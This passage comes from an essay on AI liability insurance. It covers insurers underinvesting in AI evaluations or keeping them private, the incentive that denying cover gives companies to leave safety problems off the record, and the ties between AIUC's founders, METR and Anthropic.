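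Insurers have a similar problem with each other. Trout notes that if one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium the following year. An insurer may therefore spend too little on evaluation, or keep the results private. Private results still affect the premium, but a hospital can't use them to choose an AI scribe unless the law makes insurers publish them.

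Insurers also gain when they find a reason not to pay. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny cover to a company's executives because of a safety problem reported inside the company. This threat might make executives fix problems sooner, but it might also make them prefer to keep problems out of written records, which would leave an evaluator with less to find. An insurer could reduce this risk by promising to pay when a company reports a problem promptly and fixes it.

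New funders can bring personal ties too. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make the case for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, and Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC. Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, and Kvist used to work for Anthropic. A favourable METR report on Anthropic could in principle make Anthropic cheaper to insure. There is no sign that these ties have affected METR's findings, and few people understand both insurance and frontier AI. But if insurers started paying for evaluations, readers of those evaluations would need to know about such ties.
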